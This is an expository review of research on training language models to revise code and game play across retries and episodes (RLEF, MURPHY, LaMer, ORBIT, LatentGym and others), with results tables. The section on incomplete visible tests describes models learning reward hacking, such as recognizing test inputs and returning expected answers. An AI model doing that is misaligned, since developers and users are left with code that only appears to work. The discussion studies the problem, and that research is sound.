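Abbasloo and Cheng had more success with a method in which the model answers a question, writes an objection to that answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection's answer is right, and then answers again. Training rewards the decision as well as both answers. On the same test, better decisions contributed 11.1 points for Qwen and 14.8 for Gemma. The model writes the objection without access to the right answer, so the objection adds no outside information.

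The content of the objection still mattered. When objections were unrelated to the answer, Qwen's average gain over the nine benchmarks was 2.7 points instead of 5.9. Objections from a larger model produced a gain of 5.1 points, no better than Qwen's own. A model can therefore learn from a second attempt even without new facts, provided it has a specific argument to judge and is rewarded for judging it correctly.

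Qwen became much better at defending right answers but worse at accepting valid corrections. When its first answer was right and the objection wrong, it kept its answer 89% of the time, up from 53%. When its first answer was wrong and the objection right, it ended with the right answer only 53% of the time, down from 84%.

A model told only that its answer is wrong can rule out just that answer, but the output of a failing test can rule out many programs at once. With such feedback, the model may do better to first submit a program that is less likely to be right, if its failure would reveal more about the error.

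## Training models to revise code against tests

When a program fails a test, a model can see the input that caused the failure, the expected output and the actual output. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained models at Meta to use this information. Their method, reinforcement learning with execution feedback, gives a model several attempts at a program within one episode. The models are now old, but the experiments still help show whether such training teaches a model to use feedback or only to make better use of extra attempts.

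### The loop in RLEF

Each episode covers one competitive programming problem:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a program.
2. The training system runs the program on the problem's public tests.
3. If a test fails, the system adds the input, the expected output and the actual output or error to the context, and asks for another try.
4. The model writes a new program, with the earlier programs and their results still in context.
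5. When a program passes the public tests, or after the third program, the system runs the latest program on private tests that the model never sees.

The model receives a reward of 1 if its final program passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. Each response without valid code carries a penalty of 0.2, because in early experiments the model wrote invalid code in responses before the last one. There is no discount, so a success on the third program earns as much as one on the first. A model could therefore use its first program as an experiment, as long as that program fails a public test. If the program passes the public tests but fails a private one, the episode ends with a reward of −1.

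Gehring and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm with a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Leaving aside a small penalty for moving away from the original model, the advantage of response *t* is

*A*ₜ = (*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T) − *V*(*c*ₜ),

where *r* is the reward for each response, *T* is the last response and *V*(*c*ₜ) is the prediction from the context before response *t*. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The problem statement and the test output get no credit, because the model didn't write them.

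Suppose the second network predicts −0.4 before the first program, −0.6 after it fails, and 0 after the second program fails with a revealing error. If the third program succeeds, the three advantages are 1.4, 1.6 and 1. The failed programs therefore get credit for the later success, something SCoRe's training rules out. A single rollout can't show whether a failure helped or the model succeeded despite it, but over many rollouts, the kinds of failure that more often lead to success get more credit.

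### Results with and without feedback

Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models and tested them on 165 programming contest problems from the CodeContests collection. They compared having the models write three independent programs with having them write up to three in succession, with feedback. In both cases, only one program counted as the final answer.

| Model | Independent programs | Revision with feedback |
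|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion parameters, after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

The last result is 40.1% in the paper's tables but 38.0% in its text. Before training, feedback made little difference, and the models often submitted the same program again. After training, they made larger changes and corrected more errors.

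When Gehring and colleagues trained the larger model on single attempts, its success rate with feedback also rose, from 27.5% to 32.9%, a gain of about five points compared with 13 for RLEF. The smaller model's rate rose only from 10.5% to 10.9%. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, drawn from a set of more than 300,000, did not improve either model's performance on the test problems.

Feedback continued to help beyond the three attempts used in training. Raising the limit on attempts per conversation made a conversation more likely to end in success. When the total number of programs was fixed, five attempts per conversation worked best, and ten brought no further benefit.

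### Replacing the true feedback

A model with three attempts may succeed by trying three different programs, without learning anything from the test output. To check whether their trained models used the output, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with the output from running an incorrect program for an unrelated problem on that problem's tests. The conversation still ended when the model's own program passed the real public tests, so the model could still tell from another request that its last program had failed.

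False feedback lowered the success rate of a single conversation, and the gap between true and false feedback widened as the number of attempts increased. The share of problems solved in at least one of ten independent conversations (pass@10) fell only slightly, because the models still wrote varied programs and one of these was often right. RLEF had therefore taught the models both to vary their programs and to use feedback to repair particular errors.

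False feedback can also mislead a model, so this experiment may exaggerate how much true feedback helps. Another experiment removed the feedback during training. The smaller model always wrote three programs and saw only a request for another try, whether or not it had passed the public tests. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, the same as after single-attempt training and well below RLEF's 16.0%. This suggests that extra attempts alone helped that model little, although it was also no longer told when an attempt had failed.

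### Models without this training

Small models often do worse when their failed attempts stay in context. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three Qwen coding models up to eight retries on short Python problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the problems when it started over each time, but 68.8% when its failed program stayed in context. Adding the real test output to a bare notice of failure made no difference. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the methods were statistically tied. When the failed program was in context, between 33% and 68% of retries produced a nearly identical program.

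In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) found that test output helped only by offsetting the harm of showing a model its failed program. Across 290 hard cases with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fresh attempts solved 26. Retries that showed the failed program solved only eight, and adding the test results brought the number back to 26. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models also became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, mainly because the text of the call was now in context.

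Newer, larger models can do much better. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive ones on two sets of coding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems when its attempts were successive, even when the only feedback was that the last program had failed. Qwen3 Coder Flash gained little from the same feedback. Across the coding experiments, 48% of its revisions were exact copies of the previous program, while Sonnet never submitted one.

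Yen and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between models' gains from more independent attempts and their gains from feedback. A high pass@k is therefore poor evidence that a model can learn from failed attempts. These tests don't show which part of Sonnet's training produced the skill.

### How MURPHY passes credit back

A failed program may be worth writing because its error reveals how to fix it. *MURPHY* (2025) estimates this value by trying several revisions of each failed program. The model first writes eight programs. It is then shown each failed program with its test results and writes up to eight revisions of it. The revisions form a tree, each branching from the program it tries to fix.

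Each program's initial score is the share of tests it passes. The main version of MURPHY then replaces a failed program's score with the best score among the program and its revisions. A second version takes the program's own score, adds the average score of its revisions and divides by two. Suppose program A passes 40% of the tests and program B passes 60%, and each gets two revisions:

| First program | Own score | Scores of revisions | Best score | Averaged score |
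|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Training then applies GRPO separately to the first programs and to each group of revisions. The best-score rule favours A, which passed fewer tests but led to a solution, while the averaging rule favours B.

The best-score rule can give a failed program too much credit. If each of eight revisions has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. Training would then often give the failed program full credit, although a user who asked for one revision would usually get another failure. The rule still worked better than the averaging rule in the experiments. After three attempts, OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about ten points higher on HumanEval with the best-score rule, and Qwen3-1.7B scored about one point higher.

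The comparison with other training methods used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Models revised against visible tests, and hidden tests determined the final score. Each cell gives the percentage solved after one attempt and after three:

| Model and problems | Base model | Multi-turn GRPO | Single-step reward | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, HumanEval | 37.2 → 46.0 | 39.0 → 41.9 | 35.2 → 41.5 | 45.5 → 52.2 |
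| OLMo-2 7B, MBPP | 19.9 → 29.6 | 28.3 → 33.6 | 22.5 → 31.6 | 29.3 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2 → 80.1 | 70.3 → 82.1 | 73.6 → 83.3 | 79.7 → 86.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 43.5 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 58.5 | 44.0 → 56.2 | 44.7 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 90.0 → 93.5 | 89.0 → 93.8 | 87.8 → 94.1 | 92.5 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 52.1 → 70.9 | 51.5 → 71.4 | 50.9 → 71.9 | 53.3 → 73.3 |

MURPHY had the best result after three attempts in every row, but not always because the model had become better at revising. On MBPP, Qwen3-1.7B recovered about 31% of its initial failures by the third attempt, up from 19% before training. For OLMo-2 on HumanEval, this share fell from 14% to 12%, so the improvement came from better first programs. The other two training methods left OLMo-2 worse at HumanEval after three attempts than it had been before training.

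Multi-turn GRPO also credits early attempts with later success, but it gives every attempt in a rollout the same advantage, so MURPHY's lead over it suggests that more precise credit helps. The single-step method of Jain and colleagues doesn't credit an attempt with later rewards, which it justifies by one-step recoverability. MURPHY outperformed it in every comparison, but the two methods also differ in other ways, including the single-step method's use of a learned scorer. The results weaken the case for ignoring later rewards but don't measure how much those rewards matter.

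On LiveCodeBench, a collection designed to avoid problems that models have already seen, MURPHY's lead after five attempts was larger on medium and hard problems than on easy ones. On the hard problems, Qwen3-4B trained with MURPHY rose from 14.3% after one attempt to 24.3% after five, while the base model rose from 10.8% to 19.2%. The model could continue revising beyond the two rounds of attempts used in training.

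### A software-repair episode

In software repair, changes to the files carry over from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent receives a report that a calendar program rejects 29 February 2028. It reproduces the bug with a short script that enters this date, then finds a function that allows only 28 days in February and changes the limit to 29.

The script now succeeds, but a project test fails because the program also accepts 29 February 2027. The agent restores the original file with git. The failed patch and its result remain in context, so the agent can see that the limit must depend on the year. Its second patch allows 29 days when the year is divisible by four. The script and the visible tests succeed, and the agent submits the patch. A hidden test then enters 29 February 1900. The repair fails because the program accepts this date, although 1900 was not a leap year.

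| Property of a trial | In this episode |
|---|---|
| Same task instance | Present: the repository and the bug stay the same |
| Memory of earlier attempts | Present: the first patch and its result stay in context |
| Informative feedback | Partial: visible tests stand in for the final score |
| Return to a starting state | Partial: the agent can restore files, but perhaps not deleted data or outside systems |
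| Credit for earlier actions | Present if the final reward covers the whole rollout |
| Repeated reward for success | Missing: the episode ends after a successful submission |

The hidden result comes too late for the agent to look for the missing exception. In a multi-episode trial that reported the score, the agent could look for it in a later episode.

Failures of this kind are common. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; not the ORBIT group) tested repair agents on 200 software bugs. Two commercial agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, completed 54% to 66% of their cases with a single edit. In 81% to 100% of their failures, the patch had passed the agent's own checks before failing the official tests. More retries before submission wouldn't help in those cases unless the agent had another reason to doubt its patch.

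### When the visible tests are incomplete

The calendar agent's error was unintentional, but a model can also learn to write code that works only on the visible tests, for instance by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this kind of specialization among the ways coding agents exploit their rewards.

In RLEF, a program that handles only the public examples is less likely to be rewarded, because it will probably fail the private tests. MURPHY uses the same tests for both feedback and reward during training, so a program that merely reproduces their expected outputs could receive full reward, even though it would probably fail the hidden tests used for evaluation.

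*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Further revision against the visible tests did not reliably close the gap.

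Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking. The agent may have been unable to make the features work together. SpecBench tested finished agents, so its results don't show whether training on retries widened the gap.

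More complete feedback may help some models. Gehring and colleagues let their trained models see failures from up to eight tests, including private ones. The larger model's success rate rose from 38.0% to 41.2%, but the smaller model's fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, possibly because it couldn't use the extra information.

### Adaptation or a debugging routine

Training on this loop can teach an agent a fixed debugging routine: reproduce the bug, edit the code, run the tests and undo any edit that breaks a test. The agent stores this routine in its weights and can follow it in almost any repository. It adapts to a particular repository when something it discovers there changes its next attempt. In the calendar example, the agent was following the routine when it undid the first patch, and it adapted when it made the limit depend on the year.

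The loop of testing and revising code rewards adaptation when the right repair depends on a hidden fact that varies between tasks and that the agent can discover. If a timeout always requires a faster algorithm, training can store that response in the weights. But the agent has to investigate when the same error has different causes in different repositories.

RLEF's false-feedback experiment shows that the models used the test output, but it doesn't show whether they used the details of an error or only made a standard response to that type of error. The unrelated output could change both the type and the details. A more precise experiment would keep the type of error and replace only the details. If success then fell, the model must have been using facts about its own program.

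Some evidence suggests that repair agents often run tests out of routine. Lin and colleagues examined 7,745 public records and found that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. Yet when the researchers stopped two commercial agents from running project code, their success rate fell by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites another experiment in which prompts that added or removed testing changed results by at most 2.6 points.

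The agents may have adapted despite these small averages, since those that couldn't run the code could still learn about the repository by reading it. Test output may also have been essential for a few bugs and unnecessary for the rest. But if an agent can fix most of its training tasks by reading the code, an outcome reward gives it little reason to learn from tests. To train that skill, a developer would need more bugs that the agent can diagnose only by running the program.

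## Experiments that compare single-episode and multi-episode training

Retries within one episode can teach a model to revise its work. Several groups have tested whether a series of episodes teaches it more by training the same model both ways and then giving each version repeated attempts at new tasks. They mostly used small games, which are easy to restart and have clear outcomes.

### Three linked episodes against 24 separate ones

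Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off. The Sokoban puzzles had two boxes on a 6-by-6 board. In MineSweeper, the agent had to open every safe cell on a 6-by-6 board with three hidden mines. Each opened cell showed how many of its neighbours contained mines. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent had to buy a product that matched a description, such as non-slip loafers in a certain colour and size for under $70. Every episode of a trial started from the same state, so the mines were in the same cells each time.

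LaMer ran eight trials per task, with a total of at most 24 episodes, to match the 24 independent episodes of ordinary training. Both methods used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. LaMer took about twice as long to train because fewer of its episodes could run in parallel.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved within one, two and three attempts (pass@1 to pass@3). The GiGPO agent's attempts are independent, while the LaMer agent sees its earlier ones.

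| Environment | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On its second attempt, LaMer solved 40% of the tasks it had failed on the first in MineSweeper, 52% in WebShop and 17% in Sokoban. GiGPO, whose second attempt was independent of the first, solved no more than 6% of its failed tasks in any of the three environments.

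LaMer's first attempts were worse than GiGPO's by 7.9 points in MineSweeper and 5.6 points in WebShop, so a user who gives the agent only one try gets a worse result on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned to explore in early episodes and adapt in later ones. It may also have had less practice at first attempts, because only eight of LaMer's episodes are first attempts, compared with all 24 in ordinary training.

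The pattern was different for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with which LaMer did better on the first attempt in both games that Jiang and colleagues tried. In Sokoban, it solved 17.6% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 20.3% within three, against 5.9% and 6.3% for GiGPO. Most of its lead therefore existed before it had an earlier episode to learn from. In MineSweeper, the lead grew from 8.6 points to 23.4 over three attempts, which looks much more like adaptation.

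The LaMer agent also played more varied games than the agent trained the ordinary way. But the untrained model played the most varied games and rarely won, so variety alone is weak evidence of useful exploration.

### What memory adds at test time

An agent that sees its failed attempts has an obvious advantage over one that doesn't. In MineSweeper, for example, an agent that has just hit a mine knows where one of the mines is when the same board comes back, even if it learned this by accident. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave the GiGPO agent the same kind of memory at test time, with its earlier episodes and written reflections in context. The success rates within three attempts were:

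| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, independent attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO with memory | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Memory narrowed the gap by about a third in Sokoban and just over a quarter in MineSweeper, but slightly widened it in WebShop. Training clearly affects how well the model uses its earlier attempts, but this control can't isolate the effect of cross-episode credit, because LaMer had also practiced reading records of past episodes and writing reflections, while the GiGPO agent did both for the first time in the test. An agent can learn to use what it finds by chance without being rewarded for exploring, as in the box example, and some of LaMer's advantage may come from this kind of learning.

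The form of the memory also mattered. Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer with only the full records of earlier episodes, with only the reflections, and with both:

| Memory between episodes | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

With records alone, LaMer did worse in Sokoban than ordinary training, even when the ordinary agent had no memory. Adding up rewards over a trial was not enough in Sokoban, and the agent also needed a step for putting its mistakes into words. The developer supplies part of that step by telling the model, in the reflection prompt, that it failed and asking it to identify its mistakes and write a better plan.

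The reflections can be poor. In one that Jiang and colleagues published, the MineSweeper agent recommends a cell because it has no opened neighbours, then in the next sentence uses a clue from an opened neighbour. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections work better than full records because they are shorter and more focused, which may be true even when the reasoning is unsound.

A discount factor of 0.6 between episodes gave the best results in Sokoban and WebShop, while 0.9 was best in MineSweeper. Higher factors favour exploration, which should help most when an early episode can uncover hidden facts. This explanation fits MineSweeper better than WebShop, where the lower factor worked best even though most information is also hidden at the start.

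### Tests on unfamiliar games

An agent that has learned how to learn should adapt to tasks unlike those in training. Jiang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four types of chore, including cleaning and heating objects, and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and on 50.2% of the tasks that involve moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. It also still led by 10 points in Sokoban with more boxes and by 5 points in MineSweeper with more mines. However, the new tasks are fairly similar to the training tasks. For example, cooling an object takes much the same steps as heating one.

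Lin and colleagues made a bigger change in their tests of ORBIT. They trained Qwen3-8B on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, and tested it on two games that it had not trained on. In Maze, the agent sees only the squares next to it and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses at a hidden sequence and gets feedback on each. The comparison model trained on the same five games, but each episode stood alone and earned a reward only for its own success. Each model then played three episodes of every test task with the earlier ones in context. The table shows how often it succeeded in the third:

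| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single-episode training | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In Maze, single-episode training produced about 70% of ORBIT's improvement, and the model trained with ORBIT solved about 26 more of the 256 mazes. In Mastermind, ORBIT more than doubled the model's success rate, while single-episode training lowered it.

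The single-episode model had already practised something like retrying within an episode, because Hangman and Wordle both allow up to ten guesses per episode, with feedback after each. This practice did not help it in Mastermind, although the problems are closely related. The prompt describes the task as identical in each episode, which implies that the hidden sequence stays the same throughout a trial. If so, three episodes of three guesses amount to nine guesses at one sequence, and the resets remove nothing the agent needs. The single-episode model may have failed to treat feedback from before a reset as evidence about the current game because it had never seen a reset in its context during training. A model trained on single games of nine guesses might do better, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

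They also measured exploration by counting the new states that an agent visited after a failure. In the second episode, the untrained model visited 1.64 new states on average, the single-episode model 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. In the third, after two failures, the figures were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. Single-episode training, which never rewarded one episode for helping another, thus achieved about four fifths of ORBIT's increase over the untrained model in the second episode. Reinforcement learning on single answers made some models repeat their mistakes, but training on multi-step games seems to have had the opposite effect here.

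The measure compares the agents imperfectly because it covers only the tasks that each agent failed, and the three agents failed different tasks. An agent that explores more in its first episode also has fewer new states left to find. ORBIT and the single-episode model might therefore differ more in how well they chose where to explore than the small difference in this measure suggests.

ORBIT doesn't prompt the model to write reflections, but the model sometimes writes them anyway. In one published maze, it begins the third episode by summarizing the two routes that failed. At a familiar junction, it writes that going up had failed before, then turns right and finds the goal. Lin and colleagues left the model's reasoning mode on, so it could reason over the full record before each move. Jiang and colleagues had switched this mode off, which may be why their agent relied so heavily on separate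 reflections in Sokoban.

Larger models gained more from ORBIT. Across models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, success rose most in the third episode and changed little in the first, where it fell for the largest model. The 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games. For this size comparison, Lin and colleagues used the checkpoint of each model with the best third-episode results during training, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

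### Learning from one game to the next

Workers learn from repeating one task and also from doing a series of different ones, such as customer requests that share a cause. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built a set of games to study the second kind of learning. An agent plays ten games in a row with everything kept in context, and all ten share a hidden regularity, which they call the latent.

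In number guessing, the agent has up to 30 guesses to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and learns after each whether the target is higher or lower. The targets in all ten games come from the same set of three numbers, which the prompt doesn't mention. An agent can find any one target by binary search, but it has to compare targets from different games to notice the pattern. Retrying a single game can't teach it the pattern, because it learns nothing more from that game after finding the number.

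The other games have similar patterns. In Secretary, the agent sees 20 candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next, and the best candidate might always be the second one shown. In Word Ladder, the agent changes one word into another through a chain of intermediate words, and useful words recur from game to game.

Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two ways. Single-task training used one game at a time. Cross-task training used the whole series of ten, and GRPO compared series by their total reward. As well as the total, they report a measure they call gain. If *r*₁ is the average reward in the first game and *r*₁₀ in the last, the gain is

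(*r*₁₀ − *r*₁) / *r*₁.

A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is a gain of 100%, while a rise from 0.9 to 1 is only 11%. Mittal and colleagues warn that a weak start can inflate the measure and a strong start leaves little room for improvement, so the total reward matters too. In the table, each cell gives the total over ten games, with the gain in brackets:

| Game | Before training | Single-task training | Cross-task training |
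|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 (−18%) | 3.36 (−11%) | 5.78 (+75%) |
| Mastermind | 4.32 (−4%) | 5.12 (−18%) | 7.13 (+3%) |
| Hangman | 3.47 (−3%) | 5.53 (−5%) | 6.48 (+5%) |
| Word Ladder | 5.35 (−5%) | 8.80 (−2%) | 9.20 (+1%) |
| Secretary | 4.58 (+15%) | 7.07 (+3%) | 7.60 (+24%) |
| Wordle | 2.54 (+8%) | 3.26 (−61%) | 6.23 (+11%) |

Number guessing provides the clearest evidence of learning across games. Judging from the published figures, both trained models started at about the same level, 0.36 after cross-task training and 0.35 after single-task training. By the last game, the cross-task model had risen to 0.63, while the single-task model had slipped to 0.31. The cross-task model was still far from perfect. Binary search takes about nine guesses on average for a range of 1,000, which would earn a total of about 8.2 under the game's scoring, or 7.5 for the range of 10,000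 that some versions use. Some of the model's improvement may therefore have come from making fewer basic mistakes as the series went on.

The cross-task model also has a large lead in Wordle, but most of it may come from the model's ability to play normally with earlier games in its context. The single-task model scored about 0.62 in the first game, higher than the cross-task model's 0.55, but only 0.24 in the tenth. If it had cleared its context after each game and kept playing at its first-game level, it would have earned about 6.2 in total, almost exactly what the cross-task model earned. The same calculation for number guessing gives the single-task model only about 3.5, well short of the cross-task model's 5.78.

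Single-task training in number guessing already rewards an agent for using feedback over many guesses within one episode. Binary search is a fixed routine that works for any number, so the agent can earn that reward without learning what several numbers have in common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar gap between using feedback within a task and learning across tasks. It improved a lot over successive attempts in the coding tests of Yen and colleagues, but when Mittal and colleagues gave it number guessing without a hint, it was still starting with binary search in the ninth game.

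Mittal and colleagues separated gathering information from using it by having one agent play the first few games and another play the rest with the first agent's context. Higher rewards in the later games show that a new first agent gathered more useful information, or that a new second agent made better use of what it inherited. In number guessing, replacing a single-task agent with a cross-task agent in the first role raised later rewards by 0.7% to 17.4%, depending on when the handoff took place and which agent played second. The same replacement in the second role raised them by 13% to 30%.

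Most of the benefit in this game thus came from using information, a skill that an agent could in principle learn without cross-episode credit. However, number guessing gives an agent little reason to explore for the sake of later games, because solving a game reveals its target anyway. The balance between exploring and using information varied in the other games.

Cross-task training also earned a higher total than single-task training in five of the six games when the model was tested on hidden patterns it hadn't trained on. When Mittal and colleagues trained on three games and tested on a fourth, the total was between 2% and 21% higher than before training. This comparison doesn't include a single-task model, so the improvement might come from ordinary practice at games. They also found that models trained with only a report of success or failure after each game coped better with changes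 in feedback than models that always saw the right answer.

### Opponents and stored lessons

An agent can also use early episodes to study an opponent. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, a poker game with three cards. The agent plays three episodes against one opponent from a pool and must work out that opponent's habits from its own written reflections. Its reward for each episode is the change in score since the previous one. Without a discount, these changes add up to the score of the last episode, so the agent loses nothing by experimenting early. Yang and colleagues use a discount of 0.6, which gives some weight back to the first episode. Against a tree-search opponent in Tic-Tac-Toe, MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of final episodes, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for single-episode GiGPO. Against a stronger version of this opponent,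 which is almost impossible to beat, MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over the three episodes. In Kuhn Poker, MAGE and GiGPO both reached 65.6%, which Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum, so single-episode training was enough there.

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) keeps a memory between episodes but doesn't credit an episode's actions for rewards earned in later episodes. After each episode, the agent saves a written lesson, which it can retrieve later when it faces a similar task. Each episode earns its own reward, plus a bonus for progress. The agent estimates what fraction of the task it completed, and the bonus is the amount by which this estimate exceeds the best average success rate so far on that task. If the estimate is 0.6 and the best success rate is 0.25, even a failed episode earns 0.35. Zhang and colleagues report that RetroAgent outperformed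 meta-reinforcement learning, a form of multi-episode training, in ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and MineSweeper. However, the gains they emphasize, from 8.9% in MineSweeper to 27.1% in Sokoban, are over GRPO rather than meta-reinforcement learning. If RetroAgent's lead over meta-reinforcement learning holds up, an agent can do well in these environments without cross-episode credit. But RetroAgent changes both the memory and the reward, and the bonus depends on the agent's own judgement.

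### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

Yang and colleagues also ran LaMer, and it did worse than single-episode GiGPO in two of the environments where Jiang and colleagues had found it better. LaMer succeeded in 68.8% of final episodes in Sokoban, against 71.9% for GiGPO, and in 70.3% in WebShop, against 79.7%. Yang and colleagues used a model with its reasoning mode on, and GiGPO did much better in Sokoban than it had in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. A model that reasons carefully before each move may have less to gain from a second episode.

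This rerun is not decisive either, because researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's. The published scores are also all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test set of 128 tasks. If so, the Sokoban difference is only four puzzles. The 12-task gap in WebShop is harder to dismiss, especially since Jiang and colleagues reported a 14-point lead for LaMer in the same environment.

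All of these models are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the games are short. An episode in Lin and colleagues' experiments lasts at most ten steps, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds. Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes because the whole record had to fit into a context of about 32,000 tokens. Results from such short trials may not carry over to software repair. Larger models may also adapt across episodes without special training, as GPT-5.2 did to some extent in Maze and Mastermind.

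The format of the tests also favours multi-episode training. An agent trained on a series of episodes has already seen resets and practised with earlier attempts in its context. Both are new to an agent trained on single episodes, and the single-task model's decline in Wordle suggests how much this can affect performance. A developer who wants an agent to attempt tasks repeatedly therefore has good reason to train it in that format. But better results in these tests could come from familiarity with the format, better use of memory or deliberate exploration, and only exploration depends on crediting earlier actions for rewards in later episodes.

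### The missing comparison

To test whether retries within one episode can replace a multi-episode trial, a researcher would compare LaMer or ORBIT with an agent that makes the same number of attempts in one episode, keeps them all in context and receives one reward for the final result. None of the studies described above includes this comparison. The single-episode agents in ORBIT and LatentGym make several guesses per game, but each of their training episodes covers only one short game and so includes fewer attempts than a multi-episode trial.

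| Training | Earlier attempts in context | Credit for later success | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent episodes | no | no | Jiang and colleagues |
| Independent episodes, with memory at test time | only in the test | no | Jiang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues |
| Series of episodes, each scored separately | yes | no | Yang and colleagues |
| Series of episodes, scored together | yes | yes | all three groups |
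| Retries inside one episode, with the same budget and one final reward | yes | yes | none |

Yang and colleagues came closest with an experiment on rewards. They kept the three episodes and the reflections but scored each episode separately. The agents still improved from one episode to the next, though they finished below agents trained with MAGE's own reward. A third version added up the scores as LaMer does, so it differed from the separately scored version only in its cross-episode credit. It reached 89.8% in ALFWorld, close to MAGE's 91.4%, but barely improved in WebShop. This suggests that practice with memory can teach agents some adaptation without cross-episode credit, and that adding the credit doesn't reliably increase it.

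Retries can also improve training when the total number of attempts is fixed. In *R³L* (2026), a model reflects on an attempt, identifies where it went wrong and tries again from that point. A small Qwen model trained with eight attempts per task succeeded on 80.7% of ALFWorld tasks when all eight were independent, and on 92.8% when four were retries of the other four. Longer chains of retries lowered the rate to 91.3% for two in a row and 89.6% for four, partly because they left room for fewer distinct first attempts. The method requires an environment that can return to the middle of an episode, and the experiment did not include a multi-episode agent for comparison.

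Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that long single episodes already teach a model to recover from mistakes. They inserted a wrong action into runs by Qwen3-4B and compared what the model did next before and after ordinary training with GRPO. The trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake, a grid game, and 67.3% in a multi-turn programming task. The success rate after an inserted error rose from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake and from 22.9% to 38.5% in the programming task. In the general mix of situations, without inserted errors, the trained model chose the better action less than half the time.

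During training on the programming task, the model's reward for the whole run rose by 0.33, but the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.10. The trained model did worse than the untrained model early in a run and better later. LaMer's results in MineSweeper and WebShop also show weaker first attempts and stronger later ones, so this pattern doesn't require several episodes. The model could be exploring, but it may also become careless early on if training never penalizes mistakes that the model later repairs. Zhu and colleagues found that training helped less, or even hurt, when the model had only a few turns.

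WebShop would suit the missing comparison. Buying the wrong product currently ends the episode. A researcher could instead tell the agent that the purchase was wrong and let it return to the search page, allowing up to three purchases per episode and giving a single reward at the end. A second group of agents would train on trials of three episodes with the same total number of purchases. The researcher should then test both groups on new tasks in both formats, because an agent trained on retries might do well only when no reset interrupts its work. In MineSweeper, the researcher would also have to choose how to allow a retry, since play can't continue on a lost board. If the researcher restores the board and keeps the agent's memory, the retry becomes another episode of a trial.

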